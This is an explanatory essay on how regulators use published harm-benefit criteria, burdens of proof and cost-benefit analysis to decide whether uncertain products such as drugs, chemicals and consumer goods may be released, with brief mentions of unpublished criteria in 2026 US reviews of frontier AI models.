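# Published harm-benefit criteria for deciding whether an uncertain technology may be released

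## Release decisions and what makes one arbitrary

Governments control the sale of many products before anyone fully knows how dangerous they are. A new medicine needs a licence, a new industrial chemical goes through a review, and a safety agency can order a toy off the shelves. Each involves a release decision, meaning a decision to allow, restrict, delay or withdraw users' access to a product. Public agencies make most release decisions, but a company also makes one when it holds back its own product.

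Agencies usually work from a harm-benefit criterion, a written rule for how much harm is acceptable given the expected benefit. Legislatures write these criteria into statutes and agencies add detail in guidance, partly to keep officials from deciding arbitrarily. Whether publishing a criterion reduces arbitrary decisions, and where it stops helping, is an old question in administrative law, the body of law that governs public agencies. The question has become urgent for frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability of their time, because the US government reviewed such models in 2026 without publishing its decision criteria.

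### The two errors

An official can err by releasing a product that turns out to be harmful or by withholding one that would have done good. Delay counts as withholding while it lasts. Much of the literature uses the statistical terms Type I and Type II error for these two mistakes, but "wrongful release" and "wrongful withholding" are easier to keep apart.

Wrongly withholding a technology is harder to detect than wrongly releasing one. *The Australian experiment*, a study of how Australia chose which surgical and diagnostic procedures to pay for between 1998 and 2004, describes approving a harmful procedure as a self-correcting error, because investigators can identify and trace the victims, whereas refusing a beneficial one is not self-correcting, because nobody can identify them. A patient who would have lived on a drug that never reached the market dies of the disease, and the death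 looks like any other death from it. A product that is never sold also leaves no record of use that might later show the refusal was a mistake.

Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) base an argument about incentives on this contrast. According to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, officials rarely face much criticism for withholding a drug, except where patients have organised and protested publicly, as people with AIDS did. The Cato Institute (2016), a libertarian think tank, points out that drug companies also hesitate to antagonise the agency or alarm their investors, and mostly just supply the extra data it demands. Its example of a wrongful withholding is eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016, over the objections of some of its own reviewers, who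 doubted that the drug worked. If those reviewers were right, withholding it would not have been an error. The critics' case has this weakness more generally, because incentives explain why officials might lean towards refusal, but counting the losses means assuming that the withheld products were good.

Wrongful release is not always visible either. The Australian grid fits an operation that injures a patient on the table, but it fits badly where harm comes late or is spread across many people. If a chemical slightly raises a cancer rate over thirty years, its victims are as hard to identify as the people harmed by the lack of a drug. Correcting a wrongful release also requires that someone can withdraw the product, which is impossible with an AI model once copies of its weights, the numbers that make it work, are stored on thousands of private computers.

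A regulator can eliminate one kind of error, releasing harmful products or withholding good ones, only by often making the other. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, treat drug approval as a trade-off and look for the decision with the lowest expected loss. In the simplest version of this reasoning, let *p* be the probability that a product is harmful, *H* the loss from releasing a harmful product and *B* the loss from withholding a good one. The expected loss is *pH* from releasing and (1 − *p*)*B* from withholding, so release is the better choice whenever *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If *H* is four times *B*, the cut-off is one in five. Designers of conventional drug trials already treat one error as worse than the other. They typically accept a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass, and a 10% or 20% chance that the trial will miss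 a drug that works.

### Four senses of "arbitrary"

An arbitrary decision is different from a mistaken one, and lawyers disagree about what "arbitrary" means. Wright's *Arbitrariness* argues that no standard definition is possible, even within administrative law. Endicott's 2014 lecture, also called *Arbitrariness*, describes it as a lack of reason, and arbitrary government as rule by the mere will of the rulers. Creel and Hellman's *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), a study of automated hiring and lending, distinguishes several complaints that people make using the word. Four complaints matter for release decisions, and publishing a criterion affects each differently.

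An agency may decide like cases differently. For example, two makers may submit equally good evidence about equally dangerous products, and only one gets approval because it was assigned a more lenient reviewer. In *Lucky in Your Judge*, Waldron thinks that no legal system can eliminate this kind of luck from its courts, because judges differ in their moral and legal views. A published criterion makes reviewers' decisions more consistent because they must apply the same words, but reviewers can still reach different decisions where those words leave room for judgment.

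A decision may also be called arbitrary because nobody could have predicted it. Creel and Hellman imagine an employer who advertises the qualifications for a job and then hires on other grounds. Applicants who put in time and energy because of the advertisement might have a claim against her, but Creel and Hellman are unsure, because perhaps she met the candidates and realised that she had misunderstood what the job required. Drug makers spend years gathering the evidence that a regulator asks for, so they rely on its stated criteria more heavily than a job applicant relies on an advertisement. Publishing criteria should help most with this kind of arbitrariness, since a maker cannot plan for a test it has never seen. But an agency that learns something new about a hazard has a good reason to change its mind, as the employer would if she had misunderstood the job.

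A decision can also be arbitrary because the agency gives no reasons for it. US courts can set aside an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious", and Open Casebook, an online law textbook, illustrates the doctrine with the Federal Aviation Administration choosing which safety technology to require in aircraft. The agency has legal authority to pick any of them but must give reasons for its choice. According to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished and What Comes Next*, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) did not originally require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to document and publish its safety determinations for new chemicals. Outsiders could not tell how the EPA had reached them, even though the statutory test, "unreasonable risk", was public.

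The remaining complaint is about irrelevant motives, such as a regulator's grudge against the maker or wish to favour its rival. Creel and Hellman give the example of a manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. They observe that a duty to explain decisions helps to screen out prohibited factors such as race and sex. But an official with a bad motive can still justify the decision in the criterion's terms, and a loose criterion makes this easy. Publishing the criterion helps outsiders notice when the stated reasons fit the facts badly, though it falls well short of preventing such decisions.

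A decision can escape all four complaints and still be a bad one. An agency that refused every medicine with any side effect would be consistent, predictable and open about its reasons, but it would keep nearly every useful medicine off the market. Creel and Hellman worry more about uniformity than about arbitrariness. An applicant rejected because of one hiring manager's quirks can try another, but if every manager uses the same algorithm, its mistakes shut the same people out everywhere. Creel and Hellman even hold that a single arbitrary rejection by an employer usually wrongs nobody. That conclusion does not extend easily to a public agency, which owes people the rule of law in a way that an employer does not. The worry about uniformity still applies, because a flaw in a national regulator's single criterion affects every maker and every user at once.

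### Rules and standards

How much a published criterion constrains anyone depends on whether it is a rule or a standard. A speed limit of 60 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Both are public, but a driver doing 58 knows at the time only that she is obeying the rule. She finds out whether she met the standard when a judge later decides if 58 was reasonable on that road in that rain. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever applies a standard decides what it requires afterwards.

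The timing determines who has to work out the details. Kaplow argues that rules typically cost more than standards to create but less to use, both for people deciding how to behave and for the official judging what they did. A rule therefore tends to be worth the expense when the same situation comes up often, and a standard suits cases that are rare or unlike one another. People are also more likely to comply when they can easily work out what the law requires. A rule fits unusual cases poorly, so a speed limit of 60 is too high in fog and needlessly low on an empty motorway. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate matter, since a rule can be a single number or set different limits for each type of vehicle and hour of the day.

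Most release criteria are standards. Under a standard such as "unreasonable risk", a maker knows roughly what the regulator will weigh but doesn't learn the answer until the regulator has weighed it. The Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, complained to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) that the agency has no clear definition of the phrase and that its enforcement is therefore selective and arbitrary. The complaint doesn't prove selective enforcement, but Kaplow's account helps explain why a maker would find the phrase hard to plan around. According to E&E News' *Capito releases draft TSCA reform bill* (2026), a Senate committee's draft revision of the chemicals law would define "unreasonable risk", which would make the standard somewhat more like a rule.

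In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, argued that to minimise injustice where officials are free to choose, governments should abolish unnecessary discretion. They should confine the rest mainly by making rules, structure it by working in the open, and check it through supervision and review. He believed that officials do reasonably well under rules and nearly as well under looser principles, and that injustice is worst where neither gives much guidance and officials can decide by emotion or favouritism. But he did not want a rule for everything. Remington, in a review of the book, takes one of its main implications to be that every government decision has an optimum point between strict law and total discretion, which research should try to find.

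The sociologist Albert Reiss (1970), reviewing the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, objected that Davis never explains how to find the optimum and offers no before-and-after studies to show that injustice falls when an agency adopts rules. He argued that rules might even increase discretion, because more administrative detail gives an official more to choose among. Reiss guessed that openness protects people better than rules or review do, but that it is also the easiest for officials to subvert, much as a judge with a public courtroom can settle matters in chambers. He also saw a difficulty with professionals, who are trained to judge the individual case, while a bureaucracy expects its staff to apply rules with little choice. The physicians and toxicologists who review new products face both demands.

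### Risk, deep uncertainty and contested harm

Regulators need facts to apply even a precise rule. Under *risk*, experts can list the possible outcomes and roughly agree on how likely each one is, as they can for a well-studied side effect that strikes one patient in ten thousand. A regulator can then compare *p* with the cut-off. Under *deep uncertainty*, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or cannot even list the outcomes, so even if there is a cut-off, the regulator has no *p* to compare with it.

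*Contested harm* is a disagreement about values. Two people can accept the same forecast of how far a modified crop's genes will spread into wild plants, but disagree about whether the spread is itself damage or counts as damage only if it leaves some person or animal worse off. Field trials can't settle that disagreement, so whoever writes the criterion has to take a side or leave the choice to the official who applies it.

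In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, Vermeule considers decisions under deep uncertainty, when an agency cannot attach probabilities to outcomes. The agency may have no first-order reason, based on the merits of the options, to prefer one of them. It may still have a sound second-order reason to choose something, for instance that further study would not be worthwhile. Vermeule argues that even flipping a coin can then be rational, and that courts should defer to the result. A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, similarly argues that whether an explanation is reasonable cannot depend on reasons that nobody can reasonably give.

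If Vermeule is right, two agencies could treat similar cases differently without either reasoning badly. An agency in this position can at least say openly that the evidence favours neither option and that it had to choose by a deadline. This explains why it made a decision, but not why it chose that option.

### Burdens of proof and defaults

Legislatures usually set rules in advance so that no agency has to decide by chance when the evidence is inconclusive. They assign the *burden of proof*, which is the duty to supply the evidence, and set a *default outcome*, which is what happens to the product if the evidence is still inconclusive.

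The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* requires the government to refuse a new drug if the tests do not show that it is safe, if there is too little information to tell, or if there is no "substantial evidence" that it works. Ordinary consumer products, by contrast, can stay on sale until the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) justifies a safety rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the CPSC must first find that the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury, that its expected benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would be enough.

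New industrial chemicals fall in between. A maker must notify the EPA at least 90 days before starting manufacture, under *15 U.S.C. § 2604*. The agency must then make a determination, and if it finds the information insufficient, it must restrict the chemical. It must also judge, without considering costs, whether the risk is unreasonable, so its test for "unreasonable risk" differs from the one the CPSC applies under the same words.

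| Product | Written test | Burden of proof | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs (US) | Safe for the use on the label, with substantial evidence of effect | Maker | Product stays off the market |
| Consumer products (US) | Unreasonable risk of injury, with the rule's benefits in reasonable relation to its costs | Regulator | Product stays on sale |
| New industrial chemicals (US) | Unreasonable risk to health or the environment, leaving costs aside | Shared: maker gives notice and information, regulator makes the finding | Regulator restricts the chemical |
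| Genetically modified food crops (EU) | No adverse effects on human health, animal health or the environment | Maker | Product stays off the market |
| E-cigarettes (US) | "Appropriate for the protection of public health", counting users and non-users | Maker | Product stays off the market |
| Frontier models (US federal reviews, 2026) | None published | Not stated | Not stated |

If tests are inconclusive, a new pill will thus be kept out of pharmacies, while a new ladder will stay on sale. Each regulator is following its own published default, though the two decisions might seem arbitrary when compared. A published default tells a maker in advance who loses if the evidence is thin. Makers can still dispute what counts as enough evidence, as e-cigarette companies did when they challenged the FDA's denials in court. AI developers had no such notice in 2026, and there was no published test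 for judging that year's suspension of models made by Anthropic.

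## How product-safety law decides that a risk is unreasonable

Most versions of the unreasonable-risk test compare a danger with the cost of removing it. American regulators took this comparison from negligence law, which courts use to decide whether someone who caused an accident had been careful enough. Judge Learned Hand expressed it as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a dispute over a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Under the formula, an owner must take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), or B < PL.

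Suppose a company making electric heaters could fit each one with a guard for $4. Without the guard, one heater in 20,000 will burn a child at some point, and the average burn costs $200,000, including a money value for the injury itself. The expected loss is $10 per heater, so the company should fit the guard. If only one heater in 100,000 burns a child, the expected loss is $2 and the company may leave the guard off. The expected loss equals the price of the guard at one in 50,000. These figures assume that the guard prevents every burn; if it prevents half of them, only half the expected loss counts in its favour.

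The formula's result depends entirely on the three numbers put into it, so the judgment lies in estimating them. A company engineer who estimates the probability of a burn at one in 60,000 will leave the guard off, while a regulator who estimates it at one in 40,000 will require it. Among 120,000 heaters, the engineer expects two burns and the regulator three, a difference so small that accident records would hardly show which of them was right.

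### The findings in section 9

Section 9 of the US Consumer Product Safety Act requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to make written findings before it issues a safety rule. It must find that the rule is reasonably necessary to address an unreasonable risk, that its costs are reasonable relative to its benefits, that it imposes the least burdensome requirement that would adequately reduce the risk, and that it is in the public interest. Before banning a product, the CPSC must also find that no feasible safety standard would protect the public adequately. If makers already have a voluntary standard, it must find that the standard would not reduce the risk enough or that too few makers would follow it. It also has to consider how many products the rule covers, how much the public needs them, and how the rule would affect their price and availability.

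Congress did not specify a number for an acceptable risk or for a reasonable ratio of benefits to costs. It told judges to strike down a rule whose findings lack "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. The list therefore constrains the CPSC mainly by determining what the agency must prove in court.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) banned urea-formaldehyde foam, an insulation that installers pumped into the walls of houses and that gave off formaldehyde gas. According to CPSC's *Commission To Propose a Ban of Urea Formaldehyde Foam Insulation*, the foam was already in more than 500,000 homes and had prompted about 1,600 complaints of breathing trouble, irritation and nausea. The commissioners voted 3 to 2 to propose a ban. They later adopted it by 4 to 1, citing irritation, sensitisation and a possible cancer risk (CPSC, 1982).

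To estimate the cancer risk, the agency used formaldehyde measurements from 1,164 homes with the foam, which averaged 0.08 parts per million over nine years, and an experiment in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal cancer after breathing an average of 14.3 parts per million, about 180 times as much. Using a computer model, Global 79, to extrapolate from the rats to the homes, it predicted that living with the foam for nine years, 16 hours a day, would cause between 0 and 51 extra cancers per million people. If each of the 500,000 homes held three people, that would mean between 0 and about 77 extra cancers in total.

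The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, vacated the ban. In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Clark (1983) objected that the occupants of 827 of the homes had complained, so the sample could not represent an average home. A Canadian survey in the court record suggests how much this selection could matter. Foam homes that had been the subject of inquiries had 0.020 parts per million more formaldehyde than homes without foam, while randomly selected foam homes had only 0.006 more. The CPSC answered that the survey ignored the age of the foam, which gives off less gas over time. Clark also thought that one experiment on 240 rats was too small for a precise estimate, because 20 more or fewer tumours would have changed the prediction drastically.

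The evidence on irritation was also inadequate. A scientific committee had found that "somewhat less than 20%" of people might react at 0.25 parts per million, but homes with the foam rarely reached that level after the first few months, and the phrase could mean almost any share below a fifth. Clark accepted that the complaints pointed to a real problem. But he described unreasonable risk as a balancing test like the one in negligence law, and the CPSC could not apply it without showing at least roughly how likely the injury was.

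The CPSC could have fixed its sample by testing homes at random, but the objection to its rat data is harder to answer. Clark agreed with the agency that studies covering 10,000 workers would probably miss a risk of one in 20,000, since they would contain only about half an extra case. When a risk is too small to show up in studies of people and the animal evidence is too imprecise, the product stays legal by default, as the foam did. CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted* reports that the Solicitor General chose not to appeal, though he told the agency that he did not disagree with the merits of the ban.

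Courts can also reject a rule even when the hazard is easy to understand. In 2022 the Consumer Product Safety Commission voted unanimously for a standard that effectively prohibited cords on custom-made window blinds, because young children can strangle in them. The agency projected benefits of about $23 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *CPSC's Cordless Window Blind Rule Thrown Out by D.C. Circuit* (2023). The manufacturers' association sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington vacated the rule. Pan (2023), writing for the court in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. CPSC*, found that the agency had breached the public-comment requirements, wrongly relied on certain data in its cost-benefit analysis, and chosen an arbitrary effective date.

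The problem with public comment was that the CPSC had withheld some of the injury records behind the rule. *Court Vacates CPSC Rule on Custom Window Coverings over Process* (Product Safety Letter, 2023) reports that the agency argued it was protecting privacy. But the choice of incidents affects the estimated benefits, and outsiders cannot check that choice without seeing the records. The written requirements limited the agency's discretion here, but limited it less on whether the industry's voluntary standard was adequate, where the court accepted the agency's analysis.

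The judges left the CPSC free to write another rule, and they did not hold that strangulation was a reasonable risk. FDA Law Blog's *CPSC Decision Highlights Some Don’ts of Agency Rulemaking* reports that the commissioners had gone ahead against the advice of their own lawyers, so some of the trouble was avoidable. Delay also left children at risk. The Consumer Federation of America, which supported the rule in court, notes that a two-year-old died in a window covering in July 2023, two months before the ruling.

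### The asbestos ban

The original Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 contained a similar test. The EPA could restrict a chemical that presented an unreasonable risk, but it had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that gave adequate protection. In 1979 the agency began work on asbestos, a fireproof mineral whose dust causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. In 1989, after more than a hundred studies, it banned nearly all asbestos products in three stages ending in 1996. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

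That works out at roughly $2 million to $5 million per life, but the average hides large differences between products. Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit decision that struck down most of the ban, went through the EPA's estimates for the 13 years to 2000:

| Banned product | Lives saved | Cost ($ million) | Cost per life saved ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
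| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |

Smith declined to say how much a life was worth, but he did not believe Congress would think it reasonable to spend $200 million to $300 million to save about seven people. That reasoning did not apply to the whole ban, because brakes and similar parts accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefits at a comparatively low cost per life. Smith admitted that he would have been tempted to uphold the ban on those parts if the only dispute had been over the figures.

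The ban on asbestos brakes failed because the EPA had not properly assessed the substitutes. A study commissioned by the EPA had warned that substitutes might not be safe, particularly in older cars designed for asbestos brakes. If those cars stopped less well, the ban might kill more people on the roads than it saved from cancer, and the EPA had not estimated the difference. Nor had it properly assessed the substitutes for asbestos pipe, although it conceded that making PVC pipe might carry an equivalent cancer risk. Smith required the EPA to consider a substitute's danger once somebody had produced credible evidence of it, but not to test every possible substitute.

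Smith's broader objection was that the EPA had compared a total ban only with no further regulation, and had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save. He read the Act as requiring the agency to start with the least burdensome option, work out its costs and benefits, and consider a more burdensome one only if the first left too much risk. For a substance with dozens of uses, this meant a separate set of estimates for each use under each option.

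The EPA still had a lot of freedom in making those estimates, as its own calculations show:

- **When to stop counting.** The EPA counted lives saved only until 2000, although a 20-year-old starting work at the time of the ruling would have been at risk for more than thirty years after that. The short period makes the savings in the table look small. Smith's complaint was that the EPA then used the uncounted lives to justify almost any cost.
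- **When a death happens.** To discount future deaths, the agency treated each one as if it occurred on the day of exposure. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death thirty years from now counts as about 0.41 of a death today. By using the date of exposure, the EPA counted it as a whole one.
- **Who is exposed.** After the hearings had ended, the EPA filled gaps in its data with exposures from similar activities. This raised the number of deaths avoided from 120 to 168. For gaskets, these borrowed figures supplied almost 80% of the benefits, and the public had no chance to challenge them.

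The Act settled none of these choices. Smith rejected how the EPA had made them, but left the agency to pick a more suitable period. He also deferred to its decision to treat all types of asbestos fibre as similarly dangerous, which the industry disputed.

A few prohibitions survived, mainly on new uses of asbestos and on products that were no longer made. EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out* lists flooring felt, rollboard and three kinds of paper. According to Rothschild (2024), the Act was long considered a dead letter after the failed ban, and the EPA gave up on using it to prohibit chemicals. The written test had limited the agency's discretion, largely by making a ban very expensive to justify.

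### Taking cost out of the risk finding

Congress amended the Act in 2016 and split the decision in two. The EPA first decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, "without consideration of costs or non-risk factors" (Mondaq, *EPA Preliminarily Determines That 1,2-Dichloroethane Poses Unreasonable Risk To Human Health*, 2025). It then chooses restrictions. It must consider costs when choosing them, but it no longer has to prove that it chose the least burdensome option.

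Barring officials from considering cost removed an obstacle to bans, but it also removed the test for whether a risk was reasonable. In the heater example, a risk of one in 100,000 was reasonable only because the guard cost more than the expected loss. Without that comparison, officials need another way to decide when a probability is too high, and Congress did not set a numerical threshold.

The EPA's treatment of methylene chloride, a solvent in some paint strippers, shows how much a finding of unreasonable risk depends on the method. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, the agency assessed 53 uses one by one, assumed that workers wore adequate protective equipment, and found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the uses. In 2022, under the Biden administration, it stopped assuming that workers were protected and issued a single finding for the chemical as a whole. Congress had not changed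 the statutory test between 2020 and 2022. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) reports that in 2026 the agency was preparing another set of procedures, which would let it leave some uses and exposures out of an evaluation.

The EPA's 2022 finding on methylene chloride led to a rule that phased out most uses of the solvent, and the Fifth Circuit vacated both in September 2026. The court held in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA* that the agency must assess each use separately and take account of protective equipment where the evidence shows that workers wear it, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026). The judges also criticised the exposure limits. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride* reports that the EPA based its short-term limit of 16 parts per million on a single study of twelve people,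 while the workplace safety regulator's limit was 125.

The court read "unreasonable risk" as allowing some risk to users, but that reading doesn't set how much is acceptable. The court also treated the phrase as a legal standard for judges to interpret rather than a scientific finding to leave to the EPA, which shifts some discretion from the agency to the courts.

Asbestos regulation returned to the same court under the amended Act. In 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos American companies still used, with some deadlines years away. Chemical industry associations argued that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public-health groups wanted it to go further. *Asbestos Ban Under Fire* (Gelman, 2025) reports that the industry briefs still cited the "least burdensome" reasoning from 1991. The EPA asked the court to pause the case while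 it considered changes to the ban, but withdrew that request in July 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule*, 2025). ADAO (2026), an asbestos victims' group that took part in the case, reports that the government's lawyer said at the June 2026 hearing that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical.

On 19 November 2026 the judges dismissed every challenge without answering her, because none of the groups had properly shown that the rule injured its members, a condition for suing in federal court. The ban therefore remains in force. Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that it is the first asbestos ban under the Act to outlast a court challenge. But the court did not rule on whether the EPA had correctly judged the risk unreasonable, and Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry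 Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, expressly left open what the methylene chloride decision would mean for later cases.

### The European risk matrix

European regulators also grade a product's risk without counting the cost of removing it, but they use a published table. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, allows companies to sell only safe products, meaning those with no risk or only the minimum risks compatible with their use. National authorities grade the risks with the European Commission's guidelines for Safety Gate, the system through which EU countries alert one another to dangerous products.

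An assessor first describes how the product could injure someone and rates the injury from 1, which needs only first aid, to 4, which covers death and severe permanent disability. The assessor then breaks the accident into steps, estimates the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiplies them. The table converts the result into a risk level. For the two gravest kinds of injury, it runs as follows:

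| Probability over the product's lifetime | Severity 3 (lasting injury) | Severity 4 (death or severe disability) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | High | Serious |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Medium | High |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low | Medium |
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low |

Suppose a window blind with a looped cord hangs in a home with a small child. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the loop hangs within the child's reach at some time, a 1 in 100 chance that the child then puts their head through it, and a 1 in 20 chance that nobody frees the child in time. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 20,000 chance of death. Death has a severity of 4, so at this probability the risk is high.

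If the assessor thinks parents are less likely to be in the room and changes the last figure from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5, the probability rises to 1 in 5,000 and the risk becomes serious. Authorities must act quickly against a serious risk and report it through Safety Gate, so whether the rest of Europe receives an alert can depend on one assumption about how closely parents watch their children.

The table does remove some discretion. Once officials have settled on a severity and a probability, they cannot call the risk low because the maker is a large employer, or serious because a newspaper has taken up the story. Except at the extremes, the table gives a death the same risk level as a lasting injury that is ten times as likely. The Commission made that value judgment once for every product, whereas an American agency would have to argue for it each time.

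The probabilities are still open to dispute, and errors in them multiply. If each of the three estimates for the blind could be three times too high or too low, the true probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 540,000, a range that covers every risk level from serious to medium. Under the guidelines, assessors try other plausible values and check whether the level changes. Two authorities can do this carefully and still grade the same blind differently, but their worksheets will show which step they disagree about.

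## How an impact assessment weighs harms against benefits

A regulatory impact assessment is a structured estimate of the costs and benefits of a proposed rule and its alternatives. Unlike the European matrix, which grades a product's danger without counting what a safer version would cost, the assessment includes that cost. It extends Judge Hand's comparison from one precaution to several competing ones, and to harms that may appear decades after the money is spent.

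President Reagan ordered US agencies to make such comparisons for economically significant rules in 1981. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 still governs the practice (McCabe, 2026, *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president, reviews the results and publishes instructions for analysts in Circular A-4. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has its own Better Regulation guidelines. Analysts in both systems follow much the same steps, which an invented product can illustrate.

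### From the problem to the options

Suppose a company has developed a spray sealant for wooden floors. Each year, 500,000 people will each use it once. Toxicologists estimate that the fumes will give one user in 50,000, or ten of each year's users, a lung disease that kills them 20 years later.

Analysts begin with the problem. Under Executive Order 12866, an agency must identify it, including any failure of private markets, and judge how serious it is. In this case, buyers can't see the danger and won't connect a disease with a floor they sealed 20 years earlier, so they have no reason to pay extra for a safer product. Analysts at the Commission must also explain why the EU, rather than national governments, should act.

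The *baseline* is what would happen without the rule, which depends on what the law allows by default. If the sealant can go on sale unless the agency acts, the baseline is unrestricted sale and ten deaths. If the law keeps it off the market until the agency approves it, the baseline is no sealant and no deaths, and any deaths count as a harm of approval. The options rank in the same order either way, but an option can look like a gain against one baseline and a loss against the other.

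Next come the *alternatives*, which must include not regulating. The EPA's asbestos ban failed in court partly because the agency had skipped the options between a total ban and no further action. For the sealant, assume that the agency considers three:

- It could make the company pack a paper mask with each can, at $4 per user. Most people won't wear it, so it prevents a fifth of the deaths.
- It could require a safer solvent, at $60 per user, which prevents nine-tenths of them.
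- It could ban the sealant. Users would lose $90 each in benefits from the product, and all the deaths would be avoided, provided that whatever people used instead was harmless.

Multiplication gives the *effects* of each option. The mask costs $2 million and saves two people, the solvent costs $30 million and saves nine, and the ban costs $45 million and saves ten. If users in later years face the same costs and risks, one year's figures are enough to find the best option.

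### Putting money and time into the sum

To compare lives with dollars, analysts use the *value of a statistical life*. Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, explain that it derives from what a person would pay for a small reduction in the risk of dying:

Value of a statistical life = amount a person would pay ÷ reduction in the probability of death

If people will each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the value of a statistical life is $10 million, because 100,000 of them would together pay that much to prevent one expected death. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

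Analysts then discount future effects, because people generally prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later and because money invested today grows. The *net present value* (NPV) adds up every year's benefits minus its costs, after shrinking each year's figure according to how far off it is:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, r is the yearly discount rate, and Σ means adding up over all the years. Preventing a death 20 years from now is worth $10 million ÷ 1.03²⁰, or about $5.5 million today, at a rate of 3%. At 7% it is worth about $2.6 million. The sealant's costs all fall in the first year and its deaths all fall in year 20, which gives the following results, measured against unrestricted sale:

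| Option | Cost ($ million) | Lives saved | NPV at 2% ($ million) | NPV at 3% ($ million) | NPV at 7% ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask in the box | 2 | 2 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Safer solvent | 30 | 9 | 30.6 | 19.8 | −6.7 |
| Ban | 45 | 10 | 22.3 | 10.4 | −19.2 |

At 2% or 3%, the agency should require the safer solvent, and at 7% it should settle for the mask. The recommendation changes at about 4.7%. Between 4.7% and 5.6%, the solvent is still better than no rule, so analysts who compared it only with doing nothing would recommend it even though the mask is better.

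*Uncertainty analysis* means repeating the calculation with other plausible figures. For example, the injury rate can be varied while the discount rate stays at 3%. If the sealant kills fewer than about one user in 277,000, the agency should take no action. The mask is best between that rate and one in 69,000, the solvent is best between one in 69,000 and one in 18,000, and a ban is best above that. If a toxicologist put the risk at one in 80,000 instead of one in 50,000, the best option would change from the solvent to the mask.

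The last step is to choose an option. Under Executive Order 12866, an agency should select the approach with the largest net benefits unless a statute requires another. The Commission's analysts compare options by how well each achieves its aim, what it costs, and how well it fits other EU policies. They also consider proportionality, a legal test of whether a restriction goes further than its aim requires. Decision-makers in both systems are not bound by the calculations.

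### Which Circular A-4 applies

The version of the Circular in force in 2026 dates from September 2003. It has analysts report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%, so an assessment of the sealant would contain two conflicting recommendations. An official who preferred either one could cite a rate that the Circular endorses. Publishing the rates at least lets outsiders see that the decision depended on which rate was used.

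The Biden administration issued a revision in November 2023 that would have removed this conflict. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the revision dropped the 7% rate and used 2% for effects up to 2079, then rates falling gradually to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, weeks before OMB withdrew it.

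President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 31 January 2025. His order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), gives no reason specific to the Circular, though its general aim is to reduce what private parties spend on complying with regulations. Critics had already raised objections. Dudley, who used to run the OMB office that reviews regulations, thought that parts of the 2023 draft appeared designed to steer results towards the Biden administration's preferences (*Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, 2025). She objected, for example, that the draft weakened a long-standing presumption against price controls and sales quotas. Still, she thought it appropriate to update the Circular and welcomed some of the changes. Cordes, one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, also considers a revision warranted, with some caveats (*Revision of Circular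 A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

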